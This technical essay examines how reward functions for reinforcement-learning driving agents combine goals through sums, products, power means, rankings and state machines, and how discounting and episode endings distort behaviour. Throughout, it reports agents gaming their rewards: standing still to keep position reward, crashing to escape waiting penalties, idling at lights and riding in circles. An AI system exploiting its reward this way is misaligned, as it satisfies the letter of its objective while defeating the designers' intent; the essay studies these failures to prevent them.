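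*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a test for this. Before training starts, a program explores a formal model of the vehicle and its rewards and checks, for example, that the penalty for unsafe behaviour always exceeds the sum of all the other rewards. The rover's reward fails this test. Its other three branches have a combined weight of 2.5, but a hard collision adds only 1.95 because the minimum limits the penalty for being too close. If the OR goal had worked as intended and used a maximum, a hard collision would have added Chan and colleagues' full weight of 3 and outweighed the rest. A gentle bump, with the bumper at a fifth of its maximum pressure, would still have added only 1.8. The test also compares rewards at just one moment, and an agent may collect the other rewards for many steps before or after it crashes.

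### What compensation does to a trained agent

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most studies nevertheless combine their reward terms in a weighted sum, although hand-set weights transfer poorly between tasks and cannot fully resolve conflicts between safety, efficiency, comfort and traffic rules. Tuning the weights automatically often helps only a little, because the agent may still favour whichever term adds the most reward.

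Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained driving agents in the CARLA simulator with a popular reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. They measured performance with a driving score, which starts from the percentage of the route completed and falls with every infraction. The agents averaged 34 when each policy update used 256 samples, but only 2 when it used 1,024. With 1,024 samples, the agents learned to stay still on many routes, because a stationary car can keep a good position and orientation and loses only the reward for speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but not yet to steer.

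Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a product. At each step, the agent earns

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 while the agent obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower when it breaks the rule. $T$ is a penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light, either of which also ends the drive. If the agent completes 0.2 per cent of the route in a step while a rule violation sets one factor to 0.5, it earns 0.1 instead of 0.2. A stationary car earns nothing, however well it is placed.

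With this reward, the driving score rose from 21 at 256 samples to 38 at 1,024. The product was clearly worse than the sum in the first setting and much better in the second. The sum gives an untrained agent more feedback, because the agent can earn reward for improving its position before it has learned to make progress, but the agent can also get stuck at that stage. The two rewards differ in other ways too. For example, the summed one relies on a rule-based planner to decide which speed and position are desirable. The experiment therefore shows an agent exploiting compensation but does not isolate the effect of adding versus multiplying.

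Sums can also fail when two goals compete, as speed and a long gap may do on a crowded slip road. El Mabsout and colleagues illustrate this with two goals whose scores are

$$f_0=b_0(1-\alpha b_1),\qquad f_1=b_1(1-\alpha b_0)$$

where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the effort put into each goal and $\alpha$ is the strength of the competition. With $\alpha=1$, full effort on one goal and none on the other gives scores of 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Half effort on both gives 0.25 each. An agent that maximises the average therefore abandons one of the goals. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that a linear sum then behaves like an OR, which is awkward for a method that uses it for AND.

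### Rules that limit the exchange

El Mabsout and colleagues use a family of averages called power means, which lets a designer choose how far one goal can make up for another. For $n$ goals with scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the power mean is

$$\mu_p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean is the ordinary average when $p=1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ approaches minus infinity. The paper allows only values of 0 or below for AND, and proves how low the worst score can be for a given combined score. If two goals have a combined score of 0.5 under the ordinary average, one of them may have scored 0. For the same combined score, the worse goal must score at least 0.25 under the geometric mean, 0.33 under the harmonic mean ($p=-1$) and 0.5 under the minimum.

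El Mabsout and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forwards. The standard reward at each step is the robot's forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. Agents trained on this sum often earned about 1,000 points by standing still. When the researchers instead used a power mean to combine the goals of moving each limb forwards and using little effort, standing still scored almost zero. After 48,000 training steps, the agents trained with the power mean averaged 2,289 points on the *standard* reward, compared with 750 for those trained on it directly. Part of the improvement may come from the new goals rather than from how they were combined, since moving every limb is not a goal in the standard reward. The agents also combined estimates of how well they would meet each goal over time, whereas GO4RES combines the scores of a single moment.

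A designer can also transform the utilities before adding them. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of linear sums: several slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, and improving a goal that is already well satisfied counts as much as improving a failing one by the same amount. Its remedy draws on the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and later ones add less and less. Taking the square root of each driving score before averaging has a similar effect. The even driver's average rises from 0.60 to 0.77, overtaking the tailgater's, which stays at 0.67.

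Strict ways of combining scores make learning harder, though. Under the minimum, the cautious driver's total stays at its speed score of 0.40 however smoothly it drives, so the agent is rewarded only for improving its lowest score. A product or geometric mean rewards improvement on every goal, but if any score is zero, the total is zero regardless of the others. An untrained agent brakes and accelerates wildly. If its smoothness score is 0 at almost every step, its total is too, even when its speed or gap improves. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep a factor above zero if the agent cannot avoid breaking the corresponding rule early in training, as with comfort. In the merging example, the designer could keep the smoothness score at 0.1 or above.

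For a simulated driver, combining the utilities with a mixture of rules seems more sensible than using the same rule for every AND. Speed, gap and smoothness can share a weighted sum, because people trade them against one another. Reaching the lane and avoiding collisions should not be traded off in this way. Multiplying the sum by their scores, or ranking them above the other goals, would prevent that.

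### What the goal model makes easier

Chan and colleagues argue that a goal model makes a reward easier to trace, reuse and change. Each term in the formula corresponds to a goal in the diagram, and a developer can adjust a weight in the diagram and recompile instead of editing nested code. The rover example unintentionally supports the claim about tracing, because a reader can find the misplaced minimum when the diagram, the explanation and the formula are all available. But compiling the formula automatically did not prevent the error.

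Changing one part of the model can affect other parts, because the weights at an AND goal are relative. If the developer adds a fifth top-level goal with a weight of 1, the share of collision avoidance falls from 55 to 46 per cent, even though its own weight is unchanged. Grouping goals has a similar effect. In the merging driver's tree, speed, gap and smoothness sit together under "merge in an acceptable manner". With equal weights throughout, each of these three gets a ninth of the total weight and avoiding collisions gets a third. If the developer moved the three goals directly under the root, all five goals would get a fifth each, so a change meant only to tidy the diagram would make the driver give more weight to speed and less to avoiding collisions.

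This effect doesn't show in Chan and colleagues' other example, an antenna for a NASA mission. They start from an existing formula with five terms, three for signal reflection and two for gain, and draw a goal model that reproduces it. They then group the terms under two parent goals, each with a weight of 1, and present the result as equivalent, which is true only because they leave the sums unnormalised. If they normalised them as they do for the rover, each reflection term would have a share of one sixth and each gain term one quarter, instead of one fifth each.

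The two examples show that GO4RES can express rewards of this kind. Chan and colleagues do not report how well a rover parks after training on the compiled reward, or compare it with one trained on a hand-written reward. They leave a formal definition of the aggregation rules to a later paper. The developer still has to supply the goals, the utility functions and all the weights, and choose between minimum and maximum.

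Evidence on whether people find goals easier to work with is mixed. A user study in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that participants strongly preferred specifying goals, but that even non-experts were equally good at writing and interpreting reward functions. It did not test GO4RES, whose formulas may be harder to read than the rewards in the study. Schwan and Glesner also work with goal trees in *Iterative Environment Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Goal-Oriented Specification*, and say that finding an effective specification and translating it into a training environment are both still difficult.

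## Ranking goals instead of weighing them

A weighted sum always lets a gain on one goal make up for a loss on another. For a merging driver, enough extra speed can make up for a shorter gap. A designer who doesn't want to trade safety for other goals can rank the goals instead. Lexicographic order compares options the way a dictionary orders words, so the second goal matters only if the options tie on the first.

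Suppose the driver can enter a gap now or wait for a later one. The scores and weights are illustrative:

| Goal | Weight | Enter now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Progress | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Smoothness | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The sum gives entering now the higher score, while a ranking with safety first puts waiting ahead. To make the sum match the ranking, the designer would have to give safety more than 87.5 per cent of the weight, keeping the weights of the other two goals at three to one. If waiting were safer by only 0.01, safety would need more than 97 per cent. A large enough weight can match the ranking for any fixed list of options, but no weight works for every possible difference in safety, because the difference can be arbitrarily small.

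Designers often try to imitate a ranking by giving the most important goal a large weight in a sum. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions dominates every other goal. But *LexiSafe* (2026) found that raising the weight of crashes in a sum did not reliably reduce safety violations in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Its agent with ranked goals satisfied whichever safety goal came first, avoiding crashes or limiting speed, before it improved on the rest.

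*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the published driving rewards it examined add up their terms without giving any of them priority, so safety formally counts as much as progress. Others use hand-set weights. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, such as the weather.

### Filtering actions one goal at a time

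To use a ranking, the agent needs a separate reward for each goal. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent in the traffic simulator SUMO. For each learned goal $i$, the agent estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it can expect on that goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as the higher goals allow. It starts with the set of all actions, $A_0$, and removes those that are too far below the best:

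$$A_i=\Big\{a\in A_{i-1}:\; Q_i(s,a)\ge \max_{a'\in A_{i-1}}Q_i(s,a')-\varepsilon_i\Big\}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ determines how much worse than the best action another action may be and still remain a candidate. Without it, the lower goals would almost never matter, because learned estimates are rarely exactly equal.

Li and Czarnecki ranked four goals: legal lane changes, safety, traffic rules, and comfort with speed. Hand-written rules handled the first and last. The safety reward was −1 for a collision, or for a time to collision below three seconds and still falling, and 0 otherwise. The agent also received −1 for failing to yield, and −0.02 for failing to proceed when it had priority, which discouraged it from waiting forever.

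In 1,000 random test drives, an agent trained on a weighted sum of its goals collided 32.9 per cent of the time, and an agent trained on ranked goals collided 10.9 per cent of the time. When an agent with ranked goals also assessed the danger from each nearby car separately, it collided 3.6 per cent of the time. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without significant improvement. At one stage of training, the weighted-sum agent had fewer collisions only because it stopped abruptly in the middle of the road until the traffic cleared. The hand-written rules may have helped the agents with ranked goals, so the ranking may not account for the whole difference.

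Tolerances weaken the guarantee that the agent will never trade safety for lower-ranked goals. The agent can lose up to the tolerance at every decision, so Li and Czarnecki's guarantee limits the total loss only to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They trained with a tolerance of 0.2 and then adjusted the safety tolerance by hand. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.2 allows a total loss of 2, which is twice the penalty for a collision.

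Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out that this equation does not apply to the earlier lexicographic methods, which therefore lack theoretical guarantees. Some agents trained with these methods never reach their destination.

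The 2024 review also objects that a strict order cannot give two goals equal rank and that someone has to tune the tolerances. It recommends rulebooks, which arrange rules in a graph of priorities and can leave some pairs unranked.

### A hierarchy that sets the weights

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a driving reward on the model of a rulebook. At the top are the events that end a drive: reaching the destination, colliding or leaving the road. Below them are four levels:

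- Level 0: traffic rules
- Level 1: progress along the route and, with equal rank, risk
- Level 2: driving style, meaning a speed close to the desired one and a position near the centre of the lane
- Level 3: comfort

The agent still receives a single number. When a drive ends, it gets only the final reward, between −50 and 50. At every other step, it gets

$$R=R_{\text{rules}}+R_{\text{progress}}+R_{\text{risk}}+0.25\,R_{\text{style}}+0.0625\,R_{\text{comfort}}$$

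From level 1 downwards, each level has a quarter of the weight of the one above. The hierarchy therefore only sets the weights, and goals can still offset one another. Driving at full speed adds 1 to the reward and the greatest possible risk subtracts 1, so the two cancel out. Abouelazm and colleagues ranked progress this high because an agent that gives it the lowest weight may learn never to move.

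The main addition is the risk term, which penalises the agent for coming closer to another road user than a desired clearance $r$. For a car following another at a gap $g$, ignoring sideways distance, the penalty is

$$P=\left[\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^{4}+1\right]^{-4}$$

The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. The reward averages two such penalties. One uses a fixed clearance of 2 metres ahead. The other adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a method for calculating safe distances, and assumes a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the agent accelerates for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently.

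$$r=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{gentle}}}-\frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here $v$ is the agent's speed and $a$ its maximum acceleration. With the published values ($\rho$ = 0.3 s, $a$ = 6 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s²), two cars travelling at 5 m/s need 6 metres of clearance. An agent approaching a stationary obstacle at that speed needs 7.6 metres. If paths cross, the second penalty depends on the time to collision instead, and any value below seven seconds counts as risky. When several road users are nearby, only the one that poses the greatest risk counts.

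Abouelazm and colleagues trained agents at seven intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them at three others. They compared a reward for rules and progress, a second that added style and comfort, and the complete reward, which also added risk. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Outcome | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
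|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | Left the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | Collision | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | Left the road | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 | Left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The reported 21 per cent fall in collisions matches the average difference in percentage points between the last two columns, from 50.7 to 29.6 per cent of drives. This is a relative fall of about 42 per cent. But drives that left the road rose from almost none to nearly 10 per cent, which offset almost half of the improvement and reduced it to 11.5 points across both kinds of failure. The experiment tests only the risk term, because all three rewards use the same hierarchy.

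Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, object that the 2025 reward collapses the hierarchy into one number. Their new agent estimates returns separately for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, ranked in that order. It filters actions much as Li and Czarnecki's agent does, but compares the whole range of likely returns rather than just the averages. In the densest traffic, it collided in 35.3 per cent of drives, compared with 53.8 per cent for an agent trained on a weighted sum of the same goals. An agent that made separate estimates but averaged them collided in 60.4 per cent, which suggests that the improvement came from the ranking.

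The result also depended heavily on the tolerance. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the ranked agent's collision rate to 51.2 per cent, almost as high as the weighted agent's. The researchers warn against removing the tolerance, because the agent might then stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the weighted agent's results varied widely.

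### Rewards from state machines

Some goals depend on what happened earlier. If the reward sees only the present moment, it cannot tell whether a driver indicated before changing lanes. A reward machine keeps track of the relevant history. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) defines it, the machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and two functions. At each step it reads $\sigma_t$, the set of statements that are true at that moment, such as "the indicator is on". From these and its current state $u_t$, it determines its next state and the reward:

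$$u_{t+1}=\delta_u(u_t,\sigma_t),\qquad r_t=\delta_r(u_t,\sigma_t)$$

For the merging driver, the machine could move from "not indicated" to "indicated" when the indicator comes on, and reward entering the motorway only from the "indicated" state. The agent has to observe the machine's state as well as the road. Otherwise, the same situation on the road would earn different rewards depending on a state the agent couldn't observe.

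In a reward machine, the designer writes the states, the transitions and the reward for each transition. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines conditions such as "a car is in front and too close" to train agents in particular driving behaviours. The 2024 review suggests using a different state for each driving context, but warns that designers could over-engineer how they divide driving into contexts.

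A designer can also check a state machine before training. In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues do this with UPPAAL, a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. In the MoVEMo method, the designer draws a separate machine for each goal. Each machine issues a reward for its current state, and the software combines these rewards into one number. Once the checks pass, the software translates the machines into a monitor that rewards the agent during training.

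Mallozzi and colleagues tried MoVEMo in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with six machines and 21 states. The goals included staying in the middle of the track, holding 100 km/h on straights and avoiding damage. They verified that the speed reward is negative whenever the car is more than 10 km/h below its target on a straight. They also verified that the combined reward is positive when the car is central, undamaged and close to its target speed. However, the formula for this second property seems to require the speed error to be both below and above 10 km/h. If so, no situation meets the condition, and the property holds whatever the reward is.

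On an empty track, agents trained with the verified reward completed 20 laps after 2.1 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for agents trained with an existing formula that rewards speed along the track. They also spent 84 per cent of the time in the centre, compared with 61 per cent. With opponents, the agents with the verified reward were still slightly faster to finish, but they were stuck 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the agents with the existing formula.

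*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* presents CommonUppRoad, a tool that connects UPPAAL to a library of traffic scenarios. The tool's example reward automaton ranks safety first, then progress, then comfort. During normal driving, all three scores rise. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls and the other two stop changing. Model checking confirms that getting too close always has this effect, and that harsh acceleration or turning reduces the comfort score when safety and progress are satisfactory.

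When a car crashes, the example divides its safety score by a large number such as 100. This reduces a positive score to almost nothing but raises a negative one, so a car at −50 would rise to −0.5 by crashing. Checking that other rewards never outweigh unsafe behaviour could expose this kind of mistake before training.

In a test with one left turn at an intersection, training took 15 seconds with the automaton and 311 seconds with an ordinary reward function. The difference almost disappeared when the agent also had a safety shield, a set of permitted actions that UPPAAL computes in advance. Within the model, these actions never cause a collision or take the car off the road, whatever the other cars do. Computing the shield took another 35 seconds.

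If the check succeeds, the reward has the stated property in every state of the model. The designer may still have chosen the wrong properties, or the agent may not learn to drive as intended, as the stuck cars in TORCS illustrate. CommonUppRoad therefore verifies the trained policy separately when there is no shield. Even the shield's guarantee depends on the model. With coarse rounding or long intervals between sensor readings, the simulated car came closer to obstacles than the safe distance despite the shield. A shield also prevents the dangerous mistakes that a tester may want to study in a simulated driver.

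### Goal models that become training environments

GO4RES compiles a goal model into a reward formula and needs a separate simulator for everything else. *Towards Goal-based Generation of Reinforcement Learning Domain Simulations* (Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to generate the simulator itself from the goal model. *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning* (also Liaskos, Khan and colleagues) extends the method to continuous measurements and repeated decisions.

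The lowest elements of their tree are tasks the agent can carry out, rather than goals a sensor can measure. For each task, the designer specifies when it is possible, what outcomes it can have, how likely each is, and how much each adds to qualities such as cost or reputation. For the merging driver, entering ahead of the nearest car might require a certain gap and lead to a clean merge in 90 per cent of cases, hard braking by the other driver in 9 per cent and a collision in 1 per cent.

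A set of rules translates the diagram into a program in DT-Golog, a logic-based language for actions with uncertain outcomes. The program works with standard learning algorithms. When the agent picks a task, the program checks whether the task is possible, draws an outcome according to the probabilities, and returns the new state, the reward and whether the episode is over. The AND and OR goals determine when the agent has succeeded, whereas in GO4RES they only determine how to combine scores. The reward can still add up good and bad outcomes, so good outcomes can still compensate for bad ones in the generated environment.

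Liaskos and colleagues tested the method on a furniture manufacturer, travel planning and a heating controller, but not on driving. In the simplest manufacturing task, three standard algorithms each learned a policy worth 0.92, compared with 0.77 for random choices. When the manufacturer had to complete two orders in a row, one algorithm reached 0.95 and the other two only about 0.71.

According to the 2022 paper, a learned policy suits the real system only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In traffic, the chance that another driver will make room depends on how the merging driver approaches, so a fixed probability cannot represent it. The method therefore seems more useful for choosing between gaps than for steering and braking.

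### Drivers who trade safety for time

A strict ranking with safety first cannot describe how people drive. Li and Czarnecki believe that ranking resembles human driving, because people ensure safety before they consider traffic rules and comfort. But according to the 2024 review, risk rises as soon as a stationary car moves off, so a driver who always put safety first would never start driving. Such a ranking also cannot represent the impatient driver on the slip road, who accepts a shorter gap to save time.

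A tolerance can represent part of the trade-off between safety and progress. In the earlier example, a safety tolerance of 0.06 keeps both options, and the driver then enters now because that makes more progress. A tester could make a driver less cautious by widening the tolerance. But a driver with a tolerance of 0.06 would give up that much safety for the slightest gain in progress and would not give up 0.07 for any gain. Someone who weighs the two goals would want a larger gain for a larger risk.

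The choice can also change when the driver gets an option that it doesn't take. Suppose the driver can now stop at the end of the slip road, with a safety score of 0.97 and no progress. The tolerance then excludes any option with a safety score below 0.91, which rules out entering now. The driver makes the more cautious choice to wait, because waiting brings more progress than stopping.

Goals near the bottom of a ranking may hardly affect how the agent drives. In the five-level hierarchy of 2026, comfort matters only among actions whose scores on all four higher goals are close enough. A tester who rewards jerky driving in one agent and smooth driving in another may therefore see little difference between them. Ranking suits goals that a driver would almost never give up, such as avoiding contact, better than it suits the habits that distinguish one driver from another.

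The right order may also vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) groups similar rules so that a designer can change the priority of a whole group for a given scenario. It also describes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups until the ranking matches people's judgements of recorded drives as closely as possible. This ranking reflects how people think a car should drive, which may differ from how they drive when they are late.

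## Rewards at each step and the outcome of a whole drive

A utility function scores a single moment, but the agent maximises the return, which adds up the rewards over a whole drive. Even if the rewards rank every pair of moments correctly, the return can rank two drives wrongly, because drives differ in length and the agent receives no reward after a drive ends.

### A blocked road

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the only lane, and the simulated driver can either wait behind it or drive into it. The reward is a normalised weighted sum of costs, so no step costs more than 1. Waiting costs 0.2 per step because the driver makes no progress. A crash costs 1 and ends the episode, as researchers call a single training drive. At any one moment, waiting is rightly the cheaper choice. But with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever costs

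$$0.2\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.2}{1-0.99}=20$$

By the sixth step, the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing, so the agent does best by crashing at once. Ending the episode has the same effect as giving every later step a penalty of zero, which is the score for perfect driving. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes the same problem.

If waiting costs $w$ per step and an immediate crash costs $P$, the agent prefers to wait forever only if

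$$P>\frac{w}{1-\gamma}$$

The table gives this threshold for $w$ = 0.2, and the lower threshold that applies if the lorry moves after 60 steps and the rest of the drive adds no penalty.

| Discount factor | Crash penalty needed, endless wait | Crash penalty needed, 60-step wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 11.7 |
| 1 | no finite penalty is enough | 12 |

If the designer shortens the steps from a second to a tenth of a second and raises the discount factor to 0.999 to keep the agent equally patient, the threshold rises from 20 to 200. Cutting the cost of waiting to 0.02 per step keeps the threshold at 20.

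A crash that takes time to happen needs a larger penalty, because the agent discounts it. If the car reaches the lorry after ten steps that cost nothing, the threshold at 0.99 is 20/0.99¹⁰, or 22.1. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a general condition for settings without randomness:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

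Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a step, and $H$ is the largest number of steps between a crash becoming unavoidable and the crash itself. With rewards between −0.2 and 0 and $H$ = 10, $C$ must exceed 0.221. The agent in their model receives a penalty of $C$ at every step after the crash, forever, which adds up to 22.1. A designer who applied 0.221 only once would set the penalty a hundred times too low.

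Two published rewards that Knox and colleagues list show how much the effect of a collision penalty depends on the other terms. Both subtract 10 for a collision. The first, for urban driving in CARLA, also subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second. Waiting behind an obstacle until the 50-second limit subtracts 50 in total, or about 29 with the discounting its agent used, so the agent loses less by crashing. The second, for crossing intersections, subtracts only 0.01 every fifth of a second. With its discount factor of 0.99, even waiting forever subtracts only 1 in total, so the same collision penalty is more than enough to make waiting better than crashing.

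The penalty must also be large enough to deter the gentlest crash the agent can choose. In the 2025 reward by Abouelazm and colleagues, the penalty for a collision at a crawl is about half the penalty for one at top speed. They argue that changing the weights may reduce the problem but does not fully solve it, because a collision penalty ignores the risk of the actions before the crash. In the blocked-road case, a large enough penalty does reverse the choice. Large penalties can have side effects, though. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out.

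Another solution is to stop penalizing waits the driver cannot avoid. If there were no penalty for waiting behind the lorry, any positive crash penalty would be enough. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward has no penalty for running out of time, because a driver at an intersection may need to wait.

### A driver that gains by not arriving

Positive rewards create the opposite problem, because the agent can gain by prolonging the episode. Suppose the merging driver earns the average of its speed, gap and smoothness scores at each step, and joining the motorway ends the episode. A car parked on an empty slip road scores 0 for speed but 1 for both gap and smoothness, an average of 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever earns a total discounted reward of about 67. Unless joining the motorway earns more than that, the agent does better by staying parked.

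The same threshold applies to delaying arrival by one step. If the driver receives $u$ per step and a bonus $B$ for arriving, waiting one more step gives a higher return when $u+\gamma B>B$, that is, when $B<u/(1-\gamma)$. This condition is the same at every step, so if $B$ is below the threshold, delaying again always increases the return.

This affects how a developer converts a GO4RES cost $C$ into a reward, whether by changing the sign to get $-C$ or by taking the complement to get $1-C$. Both rank single moments identically, but with $-C$ each extra step can only lower the return, so ending the drive early, even by crashing, can give a higher return than continuing. With $1-C$, the driver behind the lorry receives a reward of 0.8 per step and waits, but it also has a reason never to reach its destination.

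Jaeger and colleagues observed a similar problem in CARLA. The popular summed reward they tested gives a car the full speed reward for standing at a red light. Some agents learned to wait through the short green phase as well, to collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the final agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. Human trainers who give rewards by hand can cause this problem too. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that they tend to give positive rewards, which leads to "positive circuits" when the discount factor is high.

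A steady positive reward is less risky if the agent cannot prolong the drive. Simulations in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route early. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a constant bonus for every frame to give the agent a reason to keep avoiding infractions after finishing. Knox and colleagues list another reward that gives up to 1 per step, but the training routes continue until the car does something wrong, so arrival never ends the episode.

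### Endings that only the simulator imposes

Simulators also stop drives that have neither succeeded nor failed. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, after which no more reward is possible, from truncation, which happens when time runs out. After a truncation, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected had the drive continued.

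Treating a time limit as a real ending can change how the agent drives. Suppose the penalty for crashing into the lorry is 15. If the limit is 100 steps, the total penalty for waiting is 12.7, so the agent waits, but if the limit is 200 steps, that total rises to 17.3 and the agent crashes. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) avoids this by including estimated rewards from after the cut-off, and *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same in CARLA.

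### How discounting makes a driver impatient

Discounting can make a simulated driver hurry even if its reward doesn't depend on time. If the only reward is 1 for arriving safely after $N$ steps, the discounted return is $\gamma^N$. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, without randomness, the best successful policy then arrives in the fewest steps. Jaeger and colleagues gave no extra reward for arriving sooner, because discounting already encourages it.

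Discounting also determines how much risk the agent will accept to save time. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 for crashing, and the agent makes ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99. To arrive one second sooner, it will accept any crash probability $p$ for which $1-p>0.99^{10}$, or up to 9.6 per cent. If the reward for crashing is −9 instead, the limit falls to about 1 per cent.

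A lower discount factor makes the driver rush towards a reward, but it also reduces the total penalty for waiting forever and the weight of a distant crash. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash 50 steps away has only 0.5 per cent of its full weight. A tester who wants an impatient driver can therefore predict the effect of an explicit penalty for lost time more easily than that of a lower discount factor.

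### Goals to achieve, goals to maintain and limits

Many of these problems come from using the same kind of per-step score for goals with different time requirements. The merging driver has to reach the lane once, keep a suitable gap throughout, and never hit another car.

| Kind of goal | Merging driver | Suitable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve once | Reach the motorway lane | A fixed total, paid on arrival or in instalments for net progress |
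| Maintain throughout | Match speed, keep a gap, change acceleration gently | A factor that reduces the reward for progress, or a cost for each avoidable lapse |
| Never cross | Avoid collisions | An ending with a penalty that outweighs any possible gain, or a rule that blocks the action |

For an achievement goal, the agent should not be able to earn the same reward twice. Jaeger and colleagues' agent can collect at most 100 points for route completion, however long it drives. A reward for any distance travelled has no such limit, and according to the 2024 review, an agent may then earn progress reward while moving away from its destination. Giving the whole reward gradually as the agent progresses has a different weakness, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with two policies. One always stops halfway, while the other completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both earn the same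 average progress reward, although passengers would probably prefer the second. Reserving part of the total reward for arrival would give the second policy a higher average.

Jaeger and colleagues' method multiplies progress by rule factors. For maintenance goals, this gives the agent no reason to dawdle or to crash to escape a wait, because waiting neither adds to the reward nor reduces it. However, the method weights behaviour by distance rather than time. A kilometre of tailgating reduces the reward by the same amount at any speed, and nothing the driver does while stationary affects the reward unless the designer extends the penalty to later steps.

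Ending the episode enforces a limit only if the agent loses reward when the episode ends. Under Jaeger and colleagues' reward, a crash at the start forfeits up to 100 points, but a crash with 2 per cent of the route left forfeits only 2, plus the fixed penalty of 1. Jaeger and colleagues keep that penalty small so that it doesn't deter an untrained agent from setting off. A limit that matters equally throughout the drive needs a penalty that doesn't depend on the remaining route, or a safety shield that blocks any action that would break the limit.

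### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent rewarded only for arriving may drive for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

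Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as an estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a drive of $N$ steps, each potential added at one step cancels out at the next, leaving only the first and last:

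$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the last term vanishes, the return of every policy that starts in the same state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their order. Shaping also lowers the expected return of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action in that state does not change.

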